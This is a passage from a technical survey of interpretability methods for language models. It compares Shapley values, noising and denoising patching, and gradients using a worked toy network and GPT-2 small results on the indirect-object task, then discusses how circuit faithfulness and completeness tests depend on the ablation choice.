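Dixit and colleagues applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight alternative subnetworks, called experts, in each of its 32 layers. Each layer sends each token through two of its eight experts. With 1,000 random orders of the 256 experts, the analysis took just under nine days on one GPU.

One expert in an early layer contributed heavily to all nine tasks, which covered arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. Removing it caused a 16 per cent drop from an average accuracy of 87.8 per cent, while removing the other seven experts in its layer made no significant difference. The experts were also ranked by their contribution to arithmetic. On school maths problems, of which the model solves about 65 per cent, removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14 per cent, about as much as removing a single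 top-ranked expert, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero.

With only a few players, a Shapley value can be calculated exactly. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides the importance of a single attention head among its query, its key and its value (which determines what the head copies). Each of the three can come from the clean prompt or the contrasting one, so there are only eight combinations per head.

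The payoff determines what a component gets credit for. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) also computes a Shapley score for attention heads, and removes the lowest-scoring ones to make the model smaller. Its payoff is the entropy of the heads' attention patterns, which measures how much the position a head attends to most varies from case to case. A head could attend to many different places and score highly without affecting any answer. The paper also keeps only the terms for single heads and pairs, which reduces the computation but leaves out effects that need three or more heads.

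### Objections and replies

One objection is that a Shapley value has no meaning until we know what replaces a component when it is "off". If a component adds the same amount to the metric on the clean and corrupted inputs, its Shapley value is that amount when "off" means zero, and 0 when "off" means its corrupted value. Ghorbani and Zou use averages, while Dixit and colleagues set neurons to zero and leave experts out of the computation. Ablation and patching involve the same choice, so this objection is no reason to prefer them.

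The average also includes networks that nobody would ever run. No input to GPT-2 small produces a state in which half of its heads are stuck at replacement values, and many small subsets leave a network barely working. A defender can reply that redundancy shows up only in damaged networks, and that noising a single head already creates unnatural states. That is true, but it doesn't make the average easy to interpret. The IOI results of Vaidyanathan and colleagues are a good example if we treat the 26 circuit heads as one player and the other 118 as a second:

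| | Effect with the other group clean | Effect with the other group corrupted | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circuit heads | 4.75 | 2.24 | 3.50 |
| 118 other heads | 1.44 | −1.08 | 0.18 |

The two values add up to 3.68. A reader could take the score of 0.18 to mean that the 118 heads hardly matter, but they matter in both states. People use the intact model, and an average that weights the two states equally doesn't describe it.

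A third objection is to the axioms, which set out a fair way for people to share money. It isn't obvious that an explanation should be fair in this sense. The condition that equal contributors get equal scores seems harmless, and the condition on sums is useful because it lets researchers calculate scores prompt by prompt and add them up. Requiring the scores to add up to the total has a bigger drawback, because it makes the AND network and the OR network each divide a total of 1 between A and B, which is why their scores are the same.

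It also makes each score depend on how we divide the network into players. If B in the AND network consists of two essential heads, counting them as separate players lowers A's score from 1/2 to 1/3, although the network hasn't changed.

The most general objection is a theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). It applies to scores for input features that satisfy two conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score must depend only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular tool that calculates Shapley values for input features, both satisfy them. For even moderately flexible classes of model, one can't conclude, without strong assumptions about the training method or the data, that a person with these scores will do better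 than random guessing at predicting how the model would behave on a changed input.

The theorem is about input features, so it doesn't automatically apply to components that are either on or off. The AND and OR networks show a small version of the same problem, since we can't tell from a score of 0.5 whether removing A will destroy the output or leave it unchanged. The best reply is that anyone with the network can remove A and see what happens. We then don't need Shapley values to predict anything, but prediction is one of the main reasons for wanting a measure of importance.

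### What the average hides

Interaction indices recover some of the lost information. For two components, the index is A's effect with B on minus its effect with B off. This is the same as the interaction from patching, with B in place of the rest of the network. It is +1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for addition, so it distinguishes the three networks that the Shapley value can't. With more components, the Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over all subsets of the others. *SPEX* (2025), a method for finding interactions in language models, cites two later versions, the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap, whose scores for single components and groups together add up to the total.

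A fuller description lists what each group of components adds beyond its smaller subgroups. Game theorists call these amounts dividends, and the Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its group. Kaufman and colleagues worked out dividends for genes that help yeast survive ultraviolet light. The metric was the survival of a strain with some genes deleted, relative to normal yeast, and their simplified formula has six groups:

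| Genes that must all be intact | Dividend |
|---|---|
| RAD18, REV3 | 0.26 |
| RAD18, RAD24 | 0.17 |
| RAD18, ELG1 | 0.12 |
| RAD18, REV3, RAD24 | 0.20 |
| RAD18, REV3, ELG1 | 0.15 |
| RAD18, RAD24, ELG1 | 0.10 |

Dividing these equally gives RAD18 a score of 0.425, REV3 0.247, RAD24 0.185 and ELG1 0.143. RAD18 is in every group, so by this formula no yeast survives without it. Its Shapley value is still less than half of the total because RAD18 can do nothing alone.

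*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* reports synergy and redundancy between pairs of heads in GPT-2 small separately, because the two can cancel to zero in a single index when a pair cooperates in some states and overlaps in others. On IOI, heads with the same role were mostly redundant, while a pair from the earliest part of the circuit was mostly synergistic. Heads 9.9 and 4.11 had patching scores close to zero but substantial synergy (0.59 and 0.46). The paper presents these as heads that only its method can find. However, both were already in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and head 4.11 ranked high by exact patching in Zhang and Wang's experiments, so its near-zero score here is probably due to the experimental set-up.

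Two other studies search for interactions in larger models. *ProxySPEX* (2025) found that interactions between attention heads, especially heads in the same layer, become much more important in the deeper layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Removing heads based on these interactions left a model that did better on history questions than one pruned by a method that scores each head separately. *Hedonic Neurons* (2025) groups MLP neurons when removing them together has a different effect from the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. In models trained to rank search results, these groups showed more synergy than groups found by ordinary clustering.

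### Dividing credit

Shapley values are suited to dividing credit for an outcome among the components that produced it together. For example, a researcher might use them to ask how much of Mixtral's arithmetic each layer accounts for, or how much of a classifier's bias is due to a handful of filters. Because the scores add up to the total, the researcher can sum them over a layer without counting anything twice. For a question about necessity, such as whether the yeast can survive without RAD18, it is better to delete the gene.

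## How can one component score high on one measure and near zero on another?

A network with three components is enough to produce most of the disagreements between these measures, and it is small enough that we can work out every score by hand. Call the components the feeder f, the primary writer p and the backup b:

f = 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input

p = f

b = f × (1 − p)

Y = p + b

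The feeder f picks up a signal from the input, and the primary writer p copies it to the output. The backup b writes the same signal, but only to the extent that p doesn't. On the clean input, f and p are 1, b is 0 and the metric Y is 1. On the corrupted input everything is 0, so noising a component in this network is the same as zeroing it. Later components recompute their outputs after every change, except when we calculate direct effects.

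### Working out the scores

Setting f to 0 in the clean run makes p = 0 and b = 0 × 1 = 0. Y falls from 1 to 0, so the feeder's noising effect is 1. Setting f to 1 in the corrupted run makes p = 1 and b = 1 × 0 = 0. Y rises from 0 to 1, so the denoising effect is also 1. The direct effect is 0, because Y is the sum of p and b and doesn't contain f. To get the gradient, we substitute p = f into the other formulas:

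Y = f + f × (1 − f) = 2f − f²

slope of Y = 2 − 2f

The slope is 2 on the corrupted input, where f is 0, and 0 on the clean input, where f is 1. If f drops from 1 to 0.99 on the clean input, p drops by 0.01, but b rises from 0 to 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so Y drops by only 0.0001.

Setting p to 0 in the clean run leaves the feeder f at 1, so b becomes 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 and Y stays at 1. The noising effect of p is therefore 0. Setting p to 1 in the corrupted run leaves b at 0, because f is 0, and Y rises to 1, so the denoising effect is 1. For the direct effect, we hold b at its original value of 0 while p goes from 1 to 0, and Y falls by 1. The gradient of Y = p + f × (1 − p) with respect to p is 1 − f, which is 0 on the clean input and 1 on the corrupted one.

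The backup outputs 0 on both inputs, so patching it in either direction replaces 0 with 0, and its noising, denoising and direct effects are all 0. Its gradient is 1 on both inputs, because b is a term in Y and no later component depends on it. Conditional co-ablation, which measures a component again after removing others, finds a nonzero effect. With p set to 0, b is 1, and setting b to 0 as well lowers Y from 1 to 0.

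For the Shapley values, we run the clean input with every subset of components on and put 0 in place of those that are off:

| Components on | f | p | b | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only f | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only p, only b, or p and b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f and p | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f and b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Y is 1 only when the feeder and at least one writer are on. Switching on f raises Y from 0 to 1 in the four of six orders where f doesn't come first, so its Shapley value is 2/3. Switching on p does so only in the order f, p, b, and switching on b only in the order f, b, p, so each has a Shapley value of 1/6.

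| Measure | Feeder f | Primary writer p | Backup b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising effect | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising effect | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Direct effect | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient on the clean input | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient on the corrupted input | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Cost of ablating it once p is gone | 1 | – | 1 |

Every component has the highest score in at least one row and a score of zero in at least one other, and none of these scores is an error.

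### What causes each disagreement

The primary writer has a noising effect of 0 and a direct effect of 1 because of redundancy. Removing p takes 1 away from Y, and b adds 1 back. The replacement value makes no difference, because on the clean input Y = p + (1 − p) = 1 for any p. The gradient of 0 on the clean input is therefore accurate for large changes to p alone as well as small ones.

The backup's zeros occur because b writes something only when f is on and p is off, and neither input produces that state. Its gradient of 1 is also correct, because the gradient measures how Y would respond if b's output changed, whether or not that output ever changes.

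The feeder has a total effect of 1 in both directions but a direct effect of 0 because p and b mediate all of its influence.

The feeder also has a noising effect of 1 and a gradient of 0 on the clean input. The cause is saturation, since the curve of Y against f flattens as f approaches 1:

| f | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 1 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0 |

Attribution patching would estimate the feeder's noising effect from the clean run as 1 × 0 = 0, and its denoising effect from the corrupted run as 1 × 2 = 2. The true value of both is 1, the average slope over the interval. The output is flat near the clean run because the backup makes up for nearly all of a small loss in f, though it makes up for none of a complete loss.

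The Shapley values of p and b are equal, although p writes the whole answer in the intact network and b writes nothing, because either can produce the answer when f is on and the other is off. The Shapley value also does not show p's denoising effect of 1, because it averages over the orders in which components are switched on. When p comes first in an order, it computes its output while f is still off, so it adds 0. Denoising inserts p's clean output directly, so the state of f doesn't matter.

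The choice of replacement value can also make the measures disagree. Replacing f with 0.5, its average over the two inputs, would lower Y only to 0.75, so the feeder's ablation effect would be 0.25 instead of 1.

### The same patterns in GPT-2 small

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. The prompts in a pair share a template, but the corrupted one has three unrelated names. The ranks below run from the largest positive effect to the most negative.

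| Head | Group | Denoising effect | Rank | Noising effect | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 1 | 0.294 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | 2 | −0.473 | 142 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | 3 | 0.378 | 10 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 133 | 1.214 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 19 | 1.082 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 63 | 0.544 | 5 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 62 | 0.451 | 7 |
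| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 | 143 | −0.828 | 143 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 144 | −1.249 | 144 |

The name movers resemble p. Head 9.9 does the most of any head to restore the preference for "Mary", but corrupting it reduces that preference only slightly. Corrupting head 9.6 even raises the logit difference, by 0.47, because the rest of the network more than compensates for the loss.

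Head 10.0's effect under noising is 46 per cent of its effect under denoising, whereas the figure for 9.9 is 11 per cent. One reason may be their position, though three heads are too few to establish this. Heads in layers 10 and 11 can respond to a change in 9.9, but only those in layer 11 can respond to a change in 10.0.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues moved six heads' outputs step by step from their clean to their corrupted values, and the interaction grew in magnitude roughly in proportion to the distance moved. It was negative for head 9.9 and positive for head 8.6. The primary writer p behaves like head 9.9, with an interaction of −0.5 when its output is patched halfway and −1 when it is patched fully.

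The heads that detect the repeated name have no counterpart in the small network. All nine duplicate token, previous token and induction heads rank between 2nd and 26th on noising. On denoising, only 5.5 makes the top 26, and the others fall as low as 139th. To reproduce this, we can add a component g, which is also 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and let both writers need it:

p = f × g

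b = f × g × (1 − p)

As in the AND circuit, corrupting f still costs 1, but restoring it alone does nothing.

On IOI, the names play the part of g. The corrupted sentence contains neither "Mary" nor "John". Inserting a duplicate token head's clean output adds the signal that a name has occurred before, but the name movers can only copy names that are in the sentence, so the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" barely changes. Denoising inserts the output of a head that has already detected the repetition, so the main reason can't be the one Vaidvanathan and colleagues give, that duplicate token heads have nothing to detect in a sentence without a repeated name.

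The negative name movers have negative effects under both denoising and noising. Patching their clean output into a corrupted run pushes it away from "Mary", and corrupting their output in a clean run pushes it toward "Mary". Any disagreement about their importance comes from how the heads are ranked. They come last by signed effect, but by size, head 10.7 has the largest noising effect of all 144 heads and the second-largest denoising effect.

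These figures are also averages over prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across pairs exceeds the absolute value of its mean. Backup head 10.6, for example, has a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of about 0.65. Its effect is probably negative on many pairs, so its score on a single prompt could be quite different from what its rank suggests.

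### Adding up the groups

Summing the separate effects within each group shows how much the choice of direction changes the picture of the circuit. The sums below come from adding the head-level results of Vaidvanathan and colleagues and do not measure joint effects.

| Group | Sum of denoising effects | Sum of noising effects |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 4.48 | 0.20 |
| 8 backup name movers | 1.07 | 0.45 |
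| 2 negative name movers | −2.46 | −2.08 |
| 4 S-inhibition heads | 0.56 | 3.67 |
| 9 duplicate token, previous token and induction heads | −0.13 | 3.42 |
| All 26 | 3.51 | 5.66 |

Denoising the heads that write the answer has nearly the full effect, while denoising the heads that work out which name to write has almost none. Noising gives the opposite result. The noising effects of the S-inhibition heads and the nine heads that detect the repetition add up to 7.09, about twice the model's usual logit difference. The sum counts the same signal twice, because the two groups pass it along in sequence and corrupting either one destroys it.

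Corrupting all 26 heads together lowers the logit difference by 4.75, which is less than the 5.66 in the table. Corrupting all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68, and does less damage than corrupting the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so the smaller drop isn't due to a few odd prompts. If these prompts resemble the original ones, on which the logit difference averaged 3.56, then corrupting every head leaves the two names with almost equal logits on average (3.56 − 3.68 = −0.12). We would expect this when no head's output depends on either name. By the same estimate, corrupting only the circuit leaves the logit difference at about −1.2, so the model favours "John". This may be because the other 118 heads still process the clean sentence, in which "John" occurs twice.

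The replacement value also matters when ablating whole groups of components. When Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside their circuit with averages over three-name sentences, the logit difference fell by 0.46. Replacing the 118 heads outside the circuit with their outputs on a single three-name sentence lowers it by 1.44. This drop is larger even though the intervention is smaller, since Wang and colleagues also ablated the circuit heads at positions where the circuit doesn't use them. The most likely reason is that a single sentence supplies specific wrong names, whereas an average blurs the names together.

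### Do the backups compensate for the name movers?

The four backup heads that behave like name movers (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) all have negative interactions, which suggests that they duplicate something in the clean network. If they duplicated the name movers, ablating the name movers should make these backups matter more. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that this doesn't happen for three of the four. This seems to conflict with Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups as a group make up for part of the loss, with their joint direct contribution rising from 0.57 to 1.68.

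The first of these studies gives the following noising effects for each backup head and repeats Wang and colleagues' descriptions of what the heads do.

| Head | Behaviour | Name movers intact | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | 0.18 | 0.27 |
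| 10.2 | Attends to both names equally and copies both | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.9 | Attends to both names equally and copies both | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" and lowers its score | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 11.2 | Attends to the first "John" and copies it | −0.36 | 0.24 |

Before we can say whether the results conflict, we need to know how the experiments differ:

| Study | Replacement for an ablated head | Measure of a head's importance | Prompts |
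|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Average over three-name sentences | Effect on the logit difference along the direct route to the output | 15 templates |
| Vaidvanathan and colleagues | Output on one matched three-name sentence | Change in the logit difference, with later components free to respond | 1,000 pairs from the same 15 templates |
| Gong and colleagues | Zero | Movement of all the logits; for the figures of 0.57 and 1.68, direct contribution to the logit difference | 96 versions of one sentence, with four random seeds |

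The results agree for the backups as a group. The eight noising effects sum to 0.45 with the name movers intact and 1.51 without them, a rise of 1.06. The direct contribution rose by 1.11. These are different quantities, so the closeness is partly luck, but in both studies the group does more once the name movers are removed. Gong and colleagues also measured how much the logit difference falls when they zero one backup at a time. The average loss per head was 0.046 in the intact model and 0.102 after they removed the name movers. The averages from the noising effects are 0.056 and 0.189, so the increase is larger in the study that seems to cast doubt on the backups.

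More than half of the rise of 1.06 comes from head 11.2 and another quarter from head 10.2, and neither behaves like a name mover. The main exception is head 10.6, which does behave like a name mover, and the two studies agree about this head. Its noising effect grows by 0.10, and Gong and colleagues report that its direct contribution grows from 0.07 to 0.21.

Ablating the name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 can't change what head 9.0 outputs, whatever the replacement or the metric, because 9.6 and 9.9 run in parallel with it in the same layer and 10.0 comes later. The same holds for 9.7. If the importance of either head changes, the cause must be the final rescaling or the response of later components.

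Heads 10.1 and 10.10 come after two of the name movers, so they could respond. One possible reason their noising effects don't change is the replacement value. Zeroing a name mover removes its output from the residual stream, whereas inserting its output from a three-name sentence adds a strong signal for some other name. A backup might respond to the missing output but not to the wrong name. Gong and colleagues tried other replacements, and their score still separated the eight backups from the other heads with an ROC-AUC between 0.96 and 0.97, against 0.94 with zeros. However, they drew those replacements from ordinary IOI prompts and pooled them over all positions, so none of them is a matched output with the wrong name in it. Rescaling accounts for only part of the growth they measured, since the backups kept about 81 per cent of it when they held the normalisation fixed.

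The metric could also matter. Less than 1 per cent of the movement in the logits that each backup causes lies along the difference between "Mary" and "John", so a head could become much more important on a measure that covers the whole vocabulary without changing its effect on the logit difference. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Gong and colleagues also computed gradient scores from the logit difference alone. The difference between these scores with and without the name movers reached an ROC-AUC between 0.91 and 0.94.

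ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the heads, so it can be high even if some backups change little. The average growth among the other heads was about zero, so even a slight increase can put a head above most of them. Only four of the eight backups appear in the top eight of the main ranking by Gong and colleagues, and six in the top 20, so two or more may barely respond.

Direct and total effects can also differ here. In the small network nothing comes after b, so when p is gone, b's direct contribution and the effect of ablating it both rise to 1. Head 10.10 is followed by two MLP layers and the heads of layer 11, including a negative name mover. These can offset an increase in what 10.10 writes, so its direct contribution could rise while the effect of ablating it stays the same. Measuring both quantities for each head, with both kinds of replacement and on the same prompts, would show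 how much of the difference comes from the gap between direct and total effects.

Neither study implies that the backups do all the compensating. In the direct contributions that Gong and colleagues report, removing the name movers takes away 2.52. The backups add 1.11, and the 133 heads that belong to neither group add 1.17 by going from −0.77 to 0.39:

| Heads | Direct contribution, name movers intact | Direct contribution, name movers zeroed |
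|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 others | −0.77 | 0.39 |

About half of the repair therefore comes from heads outside the list of backups. A likely source is negative name mover 10.7. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablate the name movers, its noising effect goes from −1.25 to 0.27, a change of 1.52, larger than the combined change in all eight backups. Head 10.7 also repeatedly appeared in the top eight when Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their direct contribution grew. Since 10.7 lowers the score of the name it attends to, it probably subtracts less when the name movers no longer favour "Mary".

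## Which measure answers which question about a circuit?

To call a set of components a circuit is to make a claim about the whole set. Each component can score high by itself even if the set fails to produce the behaviour. A set that does produce the behaviour can still leave out components that the model relies on when others are damaged. Researchers therefore test whole sets, and different tests answer different questions, as do the measures for single components.

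### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers hold a circuit to three standards:

- Faithfulness: on its own, the circuit does the task as the full model does.
- Completeness: the circuit includes everything in the model that matters for the task.
- Minimality: the circuit includes nothing else.

To run a circuit on its own, researchers leave the rest of the network in place but replace its outputs with averages or with values from a corrupted input. Mueller and colleagues score the result like this:

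faithfulness = (metric of the circuit − metric with everything ablated) / (metric of the full model − metric with everything ablated)

A faithfulness score of 1 means the circuit matches the model, and 0 means it does no better than a network with everything ablated. The score can exceed 1 or fall below 0. On IOI, noising every head in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, and noising only the heads outside the circuit lowered it by 1.44. When only heads are noised, the circuit's faithfulness is therefore (3.68 − 1.44) / 3.68, or 0.61.

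*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two definitions of completeness in use. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the idea, call a circuit complete if it and the full model still behave alike after the same parts are removed from both, whichever parts those are. There are too many combinations of parts to check, so later studies remove the whole circuit from the model and measure how badly the model then performs.

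The two definitions can give different results. An example is the small network in which a feeder f drives a primary writer p, a backup b writes only what p doesn't, and the output is p + b. Removing a part means setting it to 0.

| Circuit | Output of the circuit alone | Output of the network without the circuit | Largest gap after removing the same parts from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 1 | 1 |
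| f | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| f and p | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f and b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f, p and b | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit of f and p is faithful, and the network fails without it, so the circuit passes the later test of completeness. It fails the original test because, if we remove p from both, the circuit outputs 0 while the full network, which still has b, outputs 1. Only the whole network passes the original test, although b writes nothing when the network is intact.

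Minimality favors smaller circuits. The full model is always faithful and complete, so meeting those two standards means little unless we also limit the circuit's size. But a size limit doesn't determine whether b belongs in the circuit. b should be left out if we want the smallest set of components that gives the right output, but included if we want to predict what happens when p fails.

### Testing sufficiency and testing necessity

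Noising can test either necessity or sufficiency, depending on which parts of the network receive the corrupted values. If we noise a component or a whole circuit and the behaviour disappears, that part is necessary. If we noise everything outside a circuit and the behaviour survives, the circuit is sufficient.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists four possible designs. The last column adds the claim each design supports.

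| Input | Intervention | Result that favours the circuit | Claim about the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Noise the circuit | The behaviour disappears | Necessary |
| Clean | Noise everything else | The behaviour stays | Sufficient |
| Corrupted | Denoise the circuit | The behaviour returns | Sufficient |
| Corrupted | Denoise everything else | The behaviour stays absent | Necessary |

Noising everything outside a circuit is a stricter test of sufficiency than denoising the circuit. In the small network, denoising f restores the output completely, but noising everything except f leaves an output of 0. When we denoise f, its signal reaches the output through p, which isn't in the circuit. Miller and colleagues note that noising everything else prevents this leak. Denoising p also restores the output, because p's clean value already includes f's effect. Noising everything except p reveals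 this dependence on f.

Miller and colleagues also summarise the methods of seven earlier studies. Four ablated everything outside the circuit on clean input, and three put clean values into a corrupted run. Both designs test sufficiency, so a high score in any of these studies does not show whether the model could do the task without the circuit.

### What a search by noising leaves out

Most search methods find circuits by noising. To explain what such a search misses, Chen and colleagues add a third kind of gate to AND and OR, the ADDER gate, in which each input adds its own amount to the output.

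Noising one input of an OR gate has no effect while the other is intact. Gradient methods score each connection with all the others intact, so they miss both inputs. A greedy search such as ACDC tests the connections one at a time and permanently drops any that make little difference. It drops the first input it tests, which makes the other essential, so it keeps one of the two, and the order of the search determines which. Methods that train a mask over all the connections also keep one, since a second would make the circuit larger without making it more faithful.

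Denoising has the same blind spot for AND gates.

| Gate | Connections needed for faithfulness | Connections needed for completeness | Found by noising | Found by denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | All | Any one | All | One or none |
| OR | Any one | All | One or none | All |
| ADDER | All | All | All | All |

Completeness here means that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour. A circuit needs to include only one of an AND gate's input connections to meet this definition, because the gate fails when any one of them is removed.

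Chen and colleagues combine the two directions. Their search looks for the circuit, within a size limit, that minimises the sum of two distances:

distance between circuit and model on the clean input, with corrupted values everywhere outside the circuit

\+ distance between circuit and model on the corrupted input, with clean values everywhere outside the circuit

The distance is the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In terms of the four designs above, a circuit scores better on the sum for being sufficient (the behaviour stays when everything else is noised) and for being necessary (the behaviour stays absent when everything else is denoised).

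The experiments testing this used GPT-2 small and three methods, which were ACDC, a gradient method and a mask method. The tasks were IOI, greater-than, and choosing the right pronoun, as in "Many girls insulted themselves". At six sizes from 100 to 5,000 connections, removing the combined circuit hurt the model noticeably more than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising. The gap was widest for the gradient method, as we would expect if that method misses OR gates entirely.

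The combined circuits also varied less from run to run. Chen and colleagues repeated each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections that differed between pairs of circuits. For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, combining the directions reduced this count by about 90 for the mask method, 22 for ACDC and 5 for the gradient method. This fits the explanation that a noising search picks arbitrarily among the inputs of an OR gate.

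The gain in completeness is less impressive than it looks, because the second distance in the sum is nearly the same as the completeness test. In both, the circuit carries corrupted values while the rest of the network carries clean ones, so the result mostly confirms that the search achieved what it was optimising for. Chen and colleagues concede that their circuits are not significantly more faithful than existing ones and describe the contribution as mainly theoretical. The one exception, in their appendix, is the gradient method, for which noising alone gave clearly less faithful circuits.

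The combined search also labels the gates. Connections that appear only in the noising circuit count as AND, those only in the denoising circuit as OR, and those in both as ADDER. On IOI, the AND gates mostly joined heads with different roles, such as a duplicate token head and a previous token head feeding an induction head, while the OR gates mostly joined heads with the same role. These labels depend on the two circuits being about the same size. The proportions also depend on the search method, since ACDC found roughly equal numbers of the three kinds and the mask method found mostly ADDER connections. So the counts are weak evidence about how common each gate is in the network.

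Chen and colleagues also claim that any circuit can be decomposed into these three gates. The backup b is a counterexample, because it is active only when f is on and p is off.

### Requiring every larger set to work

A faithfulness test usually checks the network in one state, with everything outside the circuit ablated at once. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter test. On a given input, every set of parts that includes the important ones must reproduce the model's output.

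The two criteria give different results when parts outside the circuit cancel each other. Suppose three parts contribute 5, 3 and −3 to a score of 5. Ablating the last two together leaves the score at 5, so the first part alone passes the ordinary test for a faithful circuit. But ablating only the second part lowers the score to 2, and ablating only the third raises it to 8, so all three parts are important under the stricter criterion.

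Bushnaq and colleagues defend the stricter criterion by imagining a decomposition that works like a lookup table. For each training input, it has a component that reproduces the model's output on that input and is labelled the only important one there. Every input then has a faithful one-component circuit, but none of these circuits has anything to do with how the network works. The criterion rules this out because a component invented for one input would disturb the output on another whenever both were switched on. It also lets researchers merge explanations. If one set of components explains the first input and another set explains the second, the two sets together must still give the right output on both.

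Adversarial parameter decomposition applies the criterion to pieces of the network's weights instead of to heads. It splits each weight matrix into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction, and trains a second network to predict which pieces are needed for a given input. There are too many combinations to check them all, so the training tries random ones and also searches for those that do the most damage, which is why the method is called adversarial.

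The model was small, with four layers and 67 million parameters. It used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average token needed 205. With only the needed pieces switched on, the model's prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training compute. So the model predicts noticeably worse even under the ordinary test of sufficiency.

The results were worse on the stricter test, which searches for a damaging combination of supposedly unneeded pieces. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Some combinations therefore severely damage the output, although a short search doesn't find the worst of them. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this but doubt that complete robustness is desirable, since an adversary can combine tiny amounts of interference from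 many inactive parts. They are unsure how much is enough, and suggest requiring robustness to the ablations that people would realistically perform.

A circuit that is fully robust in this way can still be incomplete in Wang and colleagues' sense. In the small network, f and p together give an output of 1 whether b is on or off, so they pass, as do f and b. The criterion varies what is outside the circuit, but a hidden backup shows up only when we remove something inside it.

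### The score depends on the ablation

Wang and colleagues' circuit recovered 87 per cent of the logit difference on the IOI task. Miller and colleagues changed one detail of the test at a time and got very different scores. Ablating connections instead of whole head outputs raised the score substantially. Taking the replacement activations from a single three-name sentence instead of an average over many lowered it, as did ablating at every position instead of only those the circuit leaves out. Some versions gave scores above 100 per cent or below 0. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which ablates connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100 per cent.

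The circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.5 / 2.25, or 67 per cent. Taking each prompt's percentage first gives 50 and 200 per cent, which average 125 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher scores.

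The scores also varied widely between prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent, which happens when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. So on many prompts the circuit doesn't match the model, even though it does on average.

Miller and colleagues use a compiled model to show that some of this variation reflects a real choice about the task. The model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries each character's position, which the computation needs but which is the same for every input of a given length. The connection counts as part of the circuit if it is tested by setting its value to zero, which destroys the information, but not if it is tested by replacing its value with one from another input of the same length, which changes nothing. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues had tested three search methods on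 this model, counting the connections that matter under zeroing as the correct circuit, and none recovered it fully. When Miller and colleagues instead counted the connections that matter under replacement, and had all three methods score connections, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

The same choice arises on the IOI task. Miller and colleagues recommend replacing activations in the rest of the network with zeros if the circuit is meant to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and with their averages over similar sentences if the circuit is only meant to choose between the names. When we report that a circuit is 87 per cent faithful, we also need to say what replaced the rest of the network.

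Mueller and colleagues' benchmark supports this. On IOI in GPT-2 small, attribution patching scored 0.29 (0 is best) when it used average activations to find the circuit and 0.03 when it used activations from a matched input. Part of the matched input's advantage comes from finding the circuit with the same ablation that the benchmark uses to test it.

### Two meanings of a good circuit

A circuit without the negative name movers can do the task better than the model does. Whether that makes it a better circuit depends on whether we want to know what helps the model succeed or how the model works.

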